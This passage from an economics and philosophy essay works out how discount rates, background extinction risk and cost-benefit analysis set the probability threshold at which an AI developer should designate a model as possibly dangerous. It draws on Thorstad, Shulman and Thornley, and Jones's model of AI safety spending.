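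British officials already avoid this error in health policy. Until the current review, the Treasury's standard rate was 3.5%, but health had its own rate of 1.5% because the 2% discount for economic growth was not relevant to health. Freeman and Groom would rather have departments convert each year's health effects into money, let the value of health rise over time, and discount at the standard rate. They point out that if the value rises by 2% a year, the result is practically the same as using the 1.5% rate.

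It is an open question whether people's willingness to pay rises that fast, and Freeman and Groom want the government to measure it. If η is 2 but people pay for safety only in proportion to their income, then with 2% growth the money value of a life rises by 2% a year instead of 4%. An analyst who relies on those payments will in effect discount lives at 3% rather than 1%. Such a slow rise in payments would suggest either that η is really lower than 2 or that the payments are a poor measure of the wellbeing in a life. It wouldn't show that later lives contain less wellbeing.

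### From ρ to the threshold probability

The effect of ρ on K has a simple form if population stays constant, every year of life contains equal wellbeing, and people now alive die at a steady rate m. This example sets m at 2.5% a year, which gives the average person another 40 years. It also assumes that no other disaster would end humanity later, so the background extinction risk h is zero.

Count wellbeing in units of one year for the whole population. With discounting at ρ, all the years from now on add up to 1/ρ. People now alive also die off at rate m, so their share adds up to 1/(ρ + m). The rest belongs to future people:

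1/ρ − 1/(ρ + m) = m / (ρ × (ρ + m)).

Dividing this by the share of people now alive gives

**K = m/ρ.**

The table uses this K in the running example, where p\* = 1/(11 + 10K). L stays at 1 for every ρ, so F is still as bad as 8,000 deaths today.

| ρ | K | p\* | Part of K from more than 100 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 6.3% | 2% |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 1.7 | 3.6% | 35% |
| 0.5% (UK Treasury) | 5 | 1.6% | 72% |
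| 0.1% (Stern) | 25 | 0.38% | 94% |

Future people matter even at a 5% discount rate for impatience, because many will be born within the next few decades. A developer who uses that rate should still designate at a lower probability than one who ignores future people. The distant future accounts for almost none of the weight this developer gives to future people, but it would account for nearly all of it if the developer accepted Stern's ρ.

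Halving ρ always doubles K. As ρ approaches zero, K grows without limit and p\* approaches zero, so a developer with no impatience would have to designate every model with any chance of having the ability. That result depends on assuming that humanity would otherwise last forever.

People who are unsure about ρ should average K across the possible rates, not the rates themselves, because expected cost depends on the average of K. If a developer gives equal credence to rates of 0.1% and 1.5%, the average K is 13.3 and the corresponding p\* is 0.69%. Using the average rate of 0.8% would instead give a K of 3.1 and a p\* of 2.4%. The lower rate contributes most of the average K because the loss is much larger if that rate is right. This assumes that the two views agree on the value of present lives, so that their values of K are on the same scale.

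### Growth, population and the value of later lives

The table assumes that a year of life will always be as good as it is now. The calculation no longer includes growth discounting, but growth can still raise V because richer people may live better lives. How much it raises V depends on whether wellbeing has an upper limit.

In the usual formulas, as incomes grow, wellbeing rises without limit if η is 1 or less and levels off if η is above 1. Suppose a year of life today is worth five times what a person consumes in a year (another invented figure), and incomes grow by 2% a year. With η at 1, a year of life is 40% better after a century and three times as good after five centuries. With η at 2, it is 17% better after a century and never more than 20% better.

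At Stern's ρ of 0.1%, unlimited growth would raise K from 25 to about 112 with η at 1, but only to about 27 with η at 2. The figure of 112 is implausible because it requires people a thousand years from now to be hundreds of millions of times richer than we are. At Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5%, the same growth with η at 1 raises K only from 1.7 to 2.1. The ceiling also affects the value of extra growth that carries a risk of extinction, a trade-off that the economist Charles Jones has modelled for AI.

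Population can matter more than income. If it changes by n a year, K becomes (m + n)/(ρ − n), as long as ρ is greater than n. With Stern's ρ and a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year, K falls from 25 to 3.3, and p\* rises from 0.38% to 2.3%. A falling population therefore acts much like impatience, but for the factual reason that fewer people would be there to lose anything. If population grew at a rate of ρ or faster, K would be infinite, even with some impatience.

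In the published study *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025) tried to test how these assumptions change the value of preventing catastrophe. They estimate the benefit of halving all non-natural extinction risk between 2026 and 2125. They look up to 1.6 million years ahead, roughly the time humanity would have left if it lasted as long as *Homo erectus*. Their baseline has no discounting, because they hold that all generations deserve equal weight, and it values each year of life at a fixed sum, world output per person. At the risk levels they find plausible, they estimate a gain of 35 to 49 years of human survival, or 296 to 412 billion years of life.

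They wanted to repeat the calculation with discount rates of 1%, 2% and 7%, but any rate above 0.0001% made the benefit negative for some levels of risk. Discounting alone can't do that, because if a measure only adds good years of life, a positive rate shrinks the gain without turning it into a loss. They attributed the problem to the long horizon and to the way they modelled its end point, where they assumed that extinction happens within 1.6 million years. Growth rates above 0.01% made the benefit infinite.

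The Australian Treasury lecture cites this study as showing how sensitive the value of catastrophic risk is to discounting and growth. The lecture is right about the direction, since the benefit fell as the discount rate rose. But the highest rate that gave a result is a thousandth of Stern's ρ, so the study has no result for any rate that governments use. It also tests discounting separately from growth in the value of a life-year. At rates as high as those used for money, testing them separately would risk the mistake of discounting a fixed value per life.

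### The rates governments use

Official discount rates have changed a lot in a few years, and differently in the United States and Britain. Under Circular A-4, the 2003 US guidance on regulation, agencies discount costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration replaced these rates with a default of 2% in November 2023. In a separate appendix, the White House budget office (OMB 2023) set out default rates that it meant to update every three years. According to the National Law Review, these fell gradually to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172.

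Executive Order 14192 directed the budget office to revoke this revision and reinstate the 2003 text, according to the passage quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Accounts of regulatory costs and savings under the order use a 7% discount rate, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

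Such changes can transform the case for a policy. The US government's estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide fell from $42 under Obama to $7 or less in Trump's first term, then rose to $190 under Biden. The Cato Institute attributes much of these differences to discount rates.

For extinction, switching between these rates makes less difference than one might expect, because all three remove most of the distant future. If an official wrongly used them as ρ for lives, p\* in the running example would be 6.9% at a rate of 7%, 5.2% at 3%, and 4.3% at 2%. Separating ρ from growth discounting could matter more than choosing a rate between 2% and 7%.

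In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* still set Britain's standard discount rate at 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for impatience, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth. In September, Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury would cut the rate to 3%, which Freeman and Groom had recommended.

Freeman and Groom lower expected growth to 1.5%, raise η to 1.25, keep ρ at 0.5%, and subtract 0.5% because severe economic disasters are possible. This gives a discount rate of 1.875%, which they round to 2% after looking at market rates, a survey and practice in other countries. They then add 1% because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least. The old 1% for catastrophic risk combined the end of humanity, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, with no breakdown of how much was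 due to each.

They recommend a discount rate of only 1.5% for projects that mainly help in a disaster, such as pandemic preparedness, because money does more good in a society that has become poor. That reasoning fits a pandemic with survivors better than extinction, which leaves nobody for the money to help. In their comments on the environment, they suggest that irreversible losses such as extinction need methods that value keeping options open, instead of standard discounting.

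The 0.5% component of the British rate is the relevant part for a developer or regulator who wants an official figure for the value of future lives. In the running example, it gives a K of 5 and a p\* of 1.6% if the calculation runs for ever.

Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited British appraisals to 125 years. This limit reduces K from 5 to about 1.8 and raises p\* to 3.4%. With Stern's ρ of 0.1%, K would fall from 25 to about 2.1 and p\* would be 3.1%, so the two values of ρ give similar results under the limit. Freeman and Groom say that appraisals over very long periods are hypersensitive to the discount rate, and want a fuller analysis of welfare beyond 125 years instead of a standard rate. That analysis would have to include an estimate of how long humanity is likely to survive.

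## How background extinction risk limits the future at stake

Someone who gives every generation equal weight still has a reason to discount the future, because later generations may never exist. If a nuclear war were going to end humanity in 2100, for example, a pandemic that killed everyone in 2030 would prevent only seventy years of human life, because nobody would have been alive after 2100 anyway.

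Background extinction risk, h, is the yearly chance that humanity ends from causes that the decision does not affect. If h is constant, humanity survives for t years with probability exp(−ht). This has the same form as the discount factor for impatience, so a developer can add the two rates. With a constant population, the future-to-present ratio becomes

**K = m/(ρ + h),**

where m is still 2.5%, the share of people now alive who die each year.

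Stern's 0.1% was really a value of h, so a developer who accepts it and has no impatience still gets a K of 25 and a p\* of 0.38%. If h is one in a million, K is 25,000 and p\* is about 0.0004%, or 1 in 250,000.

### How large the background risk is

Our survival so far is evidence that the risk of extinction from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is low. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude that this risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

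Only survivors can look back at their own record, so estimates of extinction risk based on that record may be biased. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues found that this bias makes little difference unless a species needs an almost fixed length of time to become capable of science, which they consider implausible.

We can't use our ancestors' survival to estimate the risk from engineered pandemics, nuclear war or AI, because they never faced them, so the only estimates are guesses. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, counting permanent collapse as well as extinction. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for extinction by 2100, in an informal survey that didn't correct for who chose to answer. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters to someone who doesn't discount the future out of impatience.

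| Yearly background risk | Basis | K | p\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 20% a century, close to the conference median | 11 | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | Stern | 25 | 0.38% |
| 1 in 14,000 | Almost certain ceiling on natural risk | 350 | 0.028% |
| 1 in 87,000 | Probable ceiling on natural risk | 2,200 | 0.0046% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Illustration | 25,000 | 0.0004% |

The value of h matters much less to impatient people. At the British ρ of 0.5%, raising h from zero to 0.1% lowers K from 5 to 4.2 and raises p\* from 1.6% to 1.9%.

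### Why high risk makes safety this century less valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a simple model from Ord. In this model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity has the same chance, r, of dying out in each century. A century counts only if humanity survives it.

Let W be the value of the future at the start of a century. Because v and r never change, W is the same at the start of every century. Humanity gets through the century with probability 1 − r, and if it does, the world gains v and again has a future worth W ahead of it:

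W = (1 − r) × (v + W).

Solving this gives W = v × (1 − r)/r. Surviving the present century is worth v + W, or v/r. That equals the value of five centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, and a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r, and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the policy is worth

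f × r × v/r = **f × v.**

The level of risk cancels out because a policy can remove more risk in a more dangerous world, but the future it protects is shorter in the same proportion. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of it would be worth only one extra century.

People who believe both that extinction risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value usually offer the first belief as support for the second. In Thorstad's model, high risk doesn't support the second belief, and when he makes the model more realistic, high risk often counts against it.

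One such change is to cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed share. A cut from 20% to 19% adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth five centuries, so it is worth a twentieth of a century. A cut from 2% to 1% is worth half a century. The same applies to the running example, because q is a fixed chance of 1 in 100,000 rather than a share of the total risk. Removing that chance is worth less than two days of life for the whole population if the background risk is 20% a century, and a year if it is 0.1%.

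Thorstad also lets later centuries become more valuable, perhaps because more people live in them or live better. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one, a policy that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as this century at 20% risk per century and 50 times as much at 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the policy is worth 4.5 and 49,950 times as much as this century. Growth can therefore make the stakes enormous, but mainly for someone who thinks the risk is low. If every century is equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them is still worth only five-ninths of a century's value at 20% risk.

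Thorstad thinks this lets people oppose longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main concern in choosing what to do now, without relying on impatience. They can give a person born in 3000 full weight and still say that this person will probably never exist.

### The charge against published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that well-known calculations ignore background risk. One of them, which is close to the pandemic case in this example, comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. In that paper, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from biological threats would be a good use of money. They supposed that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1% of its current level, and that extinction would destroy 10^16 years of life, equivalent to a population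 of ten billion over a million years.

They had no direct evidence of the risk, so they estimated it in three ways, all of which they called rough. The first was the 2008 conference survey. The second started from the chance that research on dangerous influenza viruses causes a pandemic, and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end humanity. For the third, they extrapolated from death tolls in wars and terrorist attacks, where a few events cause most of the deaths.

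Thorstad redid the calculation with a total extinction risk of 20% a century. He also counted only the reduction in this century's risk, because he doubts that spending today can make distant centuries safer.

| Basis of the estimate | Risk of biological extinction per century | Original cost per year of life saved | Thorstad's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 |
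| Virus research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| War and terrorism | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad's highest figure for the survey should be $10,000, because his table gives the low end of the survey's range as 0.5% instead of 0.05%, and this correction helps his case. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life. The cost under the survey estimate is still within what they usually pay, while the cost under the virus estimate is above it and the third is borderline. None of the revised costs is lower than the roughly $100 per year of life that Thorstad uses as a benchmark for the best global health charities.

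Thorstad's formula reproduces the original costs if the total risk is about 1 in 10,000 a century, or one in a million a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore assumed, in effect, that humanity faces little more than natural risk once it has escaped a biological catastrophe. They did not argue for this strong assumption. A risk of 20% a century forever is also a strong assumption, because it gives humanity about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting another 5,000 years, roughly the time since the invention of writing.

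Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, which gave a K of about one million earlier, assumes a billion people on Earth at any time for a billion years. Thorstad calculates that the same correction, with a risk of 20% a century, reduces the expected number of future lives to about four billion.

A low birth rate could reduce the number of future people without any catastrophe. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which women continue to have 1.66 children on average, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If 30 billion people live for 80 years each, and the eight billion now alive have 40 years left on average, K is 7.5 and p\* is 1.2%, even when h is zero. However, the projection assumes that the birth rate stays constant for centuries, and nobody knows whether it will.

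### The time of perils

The most direct reply to Thorstad is that extinction risk is high now but will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations that gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it. Some perish, and the others survive this "time of perils" and become much safer.

*High risk, low reward* includes a version of the model in which the risk is 20% a century for a while and then drops permanently. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

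| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period followed by very low risk could restore astronomical value. But if the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity reaches safety in hardly any possible future, and surviving this century mostly means facing the risk of extinction again in the next.

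In the running example, suppose the background extinction risk h is 0.2% a year for the next 200 years and 0.001% a year after that. K is then about 1,800 and the threshold p\* is 0.0055%. If h stayed at 0.2% forever, K would be 12.5 and p\* would be 0.74%. If h stayed at 0.2% for 2,000 years before dropping to 0.001%, K would be about 62 and p\* would be 0.16%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how soon the risk falls, which no test of a model can show.

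Thorstad doubts that a period of much lower extinction risk will arrive soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds their accounts of how this would happen too thin. Better cooperation between countries would help, but he sees no reason to expect it to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more developed argument with a model. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should shift workers and research from producing goods to making the world safe. Under some conditions, this shift drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one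 towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend what they should on safety, but each country gains if others pay for it instead.

Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but Thorstad points out that a pathogen could travel with them. Colonies around distant stars would be better isolated, though they are probably many thousands of years away.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, perhaps by managing the other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, takes up that argument. It distinguishes recurring risks, such as nuclear war, from the risks of a one-time transition. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, much of the danger from it may be over. The reply also suggests a 5% to 10% probability that something will secure our long-term survival, but acknowledges that this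 is a subjective judgement.

Thorstad's objections show that nobody has made a convincing case for the time of perils, but to keep K near 12.5, a developer would have to be almost certain that safety will never come. Doubts about three or four routes to safety don't justify that much confidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger ends after 200 years, as in the example above, and a 95% chance that h stays at 0.2% for ever. K then averages about 100 and p\* is about 0.1%, much closer to the optimist's threshold than one might expect from such a pessimistic developer.

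### Averaging over uncertain rates

Uncertainty about h has a similar effect even if h never changes. Suppose the background risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% a year. Humanity can expect to last 100 years at the higher rate and 100,000 years at the lower one, which average to 50,050 years. Averaging the rates first would instead give a risk of about 0.5% a year and an expected future of only about 200 years.

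As with doubts about ρ, the first calculation is the right one. Humanity would almost certainly die out within 500 years if the risk were 1%, and would almost certainly survive if it were 0.001%, so its chance of surviving that long is close to 50%. Using the average rate would give about 8%. People alive in 500 years could be more than 99% confident that the lower risk was the true one, and would expect humanity to survive much longer.

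With L held at 1 in both cases, K is 2.5 under the high rate and 2,500 under the low one. The average K is about 1,250, which gives a p\* of 0.008%. Using the average rate instead would give a K of 5 and a p\* of 1.6%, about 200 times as high.

Weitzman (1998) proved the general result for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. He showed that one should average discount factors, the values today of a dollar in a given year, rather than the rates themselves. At high rates the factors soon shrink to almost nothing, so the average comes to depend on the lowest rate with any probability. According to Freeman, Groom and Pizer, his argument is the basis for discount rates that decline over time, which Britain and France have adopted. The argument is simpler to apply to extinction than to money, because exp(−ht) is already a probability of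 survival, and averaging it over the possible values of h is ordinary probability theory.

The result holds only if the uncertainty persists. Weitzman noted this condition for interest rates, and *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) built it into estimates from two centuries of American data. If the annual extinction risk were instead redrawn each century, with equal chances of 1% and 0.001%, a dangerous century would come sooner or later, and humanity could expect to last only about 260 years. So someone who defends a large K on these grounds has to believe that humanity may already be lastingly safe or may become so, not just that some centuries may be safe.

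If the safe case has a probability of 1% instead of 50%, humanity's expected lifetime is still about 1,100 years, K averages about 27 and p\* is 0.35%. Nearly all of that K comes from the safe case, despite its low probability. Adding even smaller chances of even longer futures would raise K further. Whether such tiny probabilities should have so much influence is a separate question.

### The paradox of doom

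Background risk may also change how much people want to prevent extinction. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a standard economic model called "perpetual youth", in which everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. They add a yearly chance that humanity dies out and assume that people are impatient only because of these two risks.

A purely selfish person doesn't care whether they die individually or in an extinction. With an annual death rate of 2.5% and an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, they discount next year's consumption by about 2.6%. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts it by only 0.1%. If births replace deaths, the family will have just as many members next year to enjoy what it has saved, so individual deaths don't make saving less worthwhile, but extinction does because it leaves no descendants.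 A planner who maximises total welfare in a constant population uses the same 0.1% rate.

Growiec and Prettner also consider people who care about descendants only to the extent that they share their genes. Each child carries about half of a parent's genes, so births make up for only part of the loss from deaths, and the discount rate falls in between.

Suppose people come to believe the extinction risk is 1% a year instead of 0.1%. The selfish person's discount rate rises from about 2.6% to 3.5%, while the altruist's rises tenfold. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it, which makes extinction more likely. They allow an exception when people believe a particular measure would lower the risk.

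That exception covers many cases. If the background extinction risk h is 0.1% a year, humanity can otherwise expect another 1,000 years, so a policy that removes a one-off 1% chance of extinction this decade is worth ten expected years of human survival. If people learn that the one-off risk is really 5%, the policy is worth 50 years. Acknowledging the one-off risk makes prevention more attractive because the policy removes it.

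If people learn instead that the background risk is 1% a year for ever, the expected future shrinks to 100 years, and removing the original one-off risk adds only one year to it, 90% less than before. A flood barrier that benefits every later generation also loses 90% of its value.

A small but lasting reduction in the permanent risk loses even more of its value when background risk is high. Permanently lowering h by 0.01 percentage points adds about 111 years when h is 0.1%, but only about one year when it is 1%. At the higher level, the measure removes a much smaller share of the risk, and the remaining risk soon eliminates most of the benefit. But if a measure could remove all of the extra permanent risk, the paradox would disappear here too, because removing a larger risk would bring a larger gain.

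The decision about a missed capability resembles the one-off policy. Designation removes the danger that q measures, so learning that q is higher always raises M and lowers p\*. The paradox applies only to h, and a developer should distinguish h from q. Ord's one-in-six estimate, for example, includes engineered pandemics and AI, so designation might remove some of that risk. One model with a q of 1 in 100,000 makes little difference to the total, but a threshold that every developer applied for decades might reduce h.

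A higher background risk lowers K, but never below zero. At 1% a year, K is 2.5 and p\* is 2.8%. At 10% a year, K is 0.25 and p\* is 7.4%. If F is still as bad as 8,000 deaths today, p\* never rises above 9.1%, its value when only people now alive are counted.

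## Cost-benefit studies that count mainly people alive now

Even a developer who gives future people no weight should designate the model in the running example once the probability of a dangerous ability passes 9.1%. Some economists and philosophers similarly argue that, whatever one thinks about future generations, people now alive have so much to lose that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes.

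The American judge Richard Posner made an early calculation of this kind in *Catastrophe* (2004). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, less than $100,000 for each person then alive. Even at that price, a physics experiment with a 1-in-10-million chance per year of destroying the world has an expected cost of $60 million a year.

The result in Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) depends much more on future lives. He supposed that a $20 billion asteroid defence would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century, and that a population of ten billion would otherwise survive on Earth for another 1.6 million years. The defence would then cost $2.50 per year of life saved. If it saved only the remaining lives of the 6.5 billion people then alive, at 40 years each, the cost would be about $150,000 per year of life, which is more than governments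 usually pay.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object to comparing estimates like Matheny's with what governments ordinarily pay to save lives. They argue that a government that funded everything that passed this test would spend more than most of its citizens would accept. Their own calculation counts only Americans, mostly those already alive.

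### What a small cut in risk is worth to Americans

Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. They combine these into a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least five billion people. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade. The world will probably have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so such an event would kill at least five in nine. Each American therefore has roughly a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

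They propose measures including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. The measures would cost about $320 billion over ten years, more than half of it for the biodefence programme in Biden's 2023 budget request, and the analysis allows for $400 billion. They expect this spending to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, but have no data that could establish this figure. They ask readers to imagine a great many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

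| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected American lives saved | 330 million × 0.055% | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years of discounting at 7% | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | 80% × $646 billion | $517 billion |

The 0.055% is five-ninths of 0.1%, rounded down. The last step leaves out children born before 2035, who account for about a fifth of the years of life saved. In the terms of the running example, K is 0.25 if these children are counted and zero if they are not. The programme is worth more than it costs even when K is zero.

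Most of these choices are deliberately unfavourable to the programme. The $7 million value per life is near the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only at the end of the decade. Discounting a fixed value per life at 7% is the mistake described earlier, but here it understates the benefit. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate, and the 0.5-point cut that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

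The assumed cut in risk is the argument's weak point. On the unfavourable assumptions, and counting only benefits to Americans now alive, the programme would no longer pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.075 percentage points instead of 0.1. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% rate, it would break even at about 0.03 points. Nobody can estimate the effect of such a varied programme that precisely, so the case depends on how far the true figure lies above these levels.

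### Whether voters would pay for the future

Shulman and Thornley think that longtermists can get most of what they want from governments without appealing to longtermism. They define a "strong longtermist policy" as one that treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. On that view, almost any sacrifice by people now alive is worthwhile if it makes extinction slightly less likely. A government could pay researchers high salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even tiny risks, or build underground colonies whose residents are permanently isolated and ready to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this, and very cautious regulation might deprive people of cures for their diseases.

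They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it. Cost-benefit analysis requires less of citizens because it values safety largely at what they would pay for it. American agencies have also had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration, so the government would only have to extend a familiar method to larger risks.

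They also claim that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. Governments now spend very little on these risks, and some of the best ways to protect the future, such as AI safety research and pathogen monitoring, also save present lives cheaply. Further measures would achieve less because the first ones would already have removed part of the danger. In one illustration, there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but the second one adopted would remove only 0.25.

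Refuges are harder to justify this way, because they would save few people now alive, though they might allow survivors to rebuild. Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermists can persuade people to give more, and cite the surveys in which people judged extinction to be worse when reminded of the long term. But the more recent finding that Americans rank preventing extinction below healthcare and education suggests that persuasion might be slow.

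The democratic argument shows a limit on what governments can do, but we can't work out how much future people matter from what voters will tolerate, because people who are not yet born can't vote. The argument also compares two extremes, and a government could choose something in between. It could count future people at Nordhaus's rate of pure time preference, which gives a K of 1.7, or at the British rate, which gives a K of 5, without moving anybody underground.

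The claim that cost-benefit policy achieves almost as much has two problems. First, some measures make each other more effective. For example, early detection of a germ helps much more if vaccines and protective equipment are ready. Second, a small remaining risk can still matter a lot to a longtermist. If cost-benefit policy cuts a 1% chance of extinction to 0.1%, and K is one million, removing the last 0.1% is worth a thousand times the lives of everyone now alive.

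Shulman and Thornley still ask longtermists to limit their political proposals to what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus what citizens will pay for out of moral concern. They think longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that people who fear extreme demands may otherwise exclude them from politics. These are good reasons to compromise, but the compromise means accepting less than longtermism recommends.

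### How much Jones's model would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how large the whole budget for AI safety should be, whereas Shulman and Thornley test one programme. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this response was optimal, but US agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per capita.

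In his model, a typical person has an income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of several years, humanity goes extinct with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the person enjoys the rest of their life, which has a discounted value of V. The best amount of spending satisfies

**u'(c) = −δ'(x) × V.**

The left side is the wellbeing the person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ'(x) is the reduction in extinction risk that this dollar buys, and multiplying it by V gives the expected wellbeing saved. The person should keep spending until the two sides are equal.

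Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors:

s / (1 − s) = ε × δ × V / (u'(c) × c)

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last factor is the money value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption, it is about 180. If ε is only 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product is 1.8%, so spending that share of GDP on safety would be worthwhile.

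Jones's main results model the effect of spending in more detail. In the baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP removes half of that removable part, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. The discount rate for wellbeing is 1% a year, and η is 2. Jones also accounts for a 40-year-old having about 30 years left when the danger arrives, which reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million before discounting.

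With no weight on future generations, optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total. This spending removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year (share of GDP) | Removable risk that it removes |
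|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 67% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 33% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 15% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 87% |

For the last row, Jones counts as many future people as there are people now. He values each at twice a person now alive, because a newborn has a whole life ahead. This makes K equal to 2, which he describes as tripling the value at stake. Solving his equation with exactly three times the value gives about 27% of GDP. His figure of 29.5% fits a factor of about 3.7, apparently because he subtracts the ten-year wait from the lives of present people only. Spending less than doubles with either factor.

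Jones then ran ten million simulations, randomly varying the risk of extinction from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million.

| Result of the simulations | Future people count for nothing | One future generation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the best spending levels | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% of GDP |
| Runs in which spending nothing is best | 33.1% | 15.0% |
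| Runs in which at least 1% of GDP is best | 65.1% | 84.2% |

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar reduces risk too little to justify its cost. With the other baseline values unchanged, this happens if the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk.

The simulation results were the same when Jones presented the work in August 2025. He added that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, was easy to justify. That is far below his baseline answer. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year makes sense in most of the cases he considered. The main change is that he now compares Covid-19 with AI risks over the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade.

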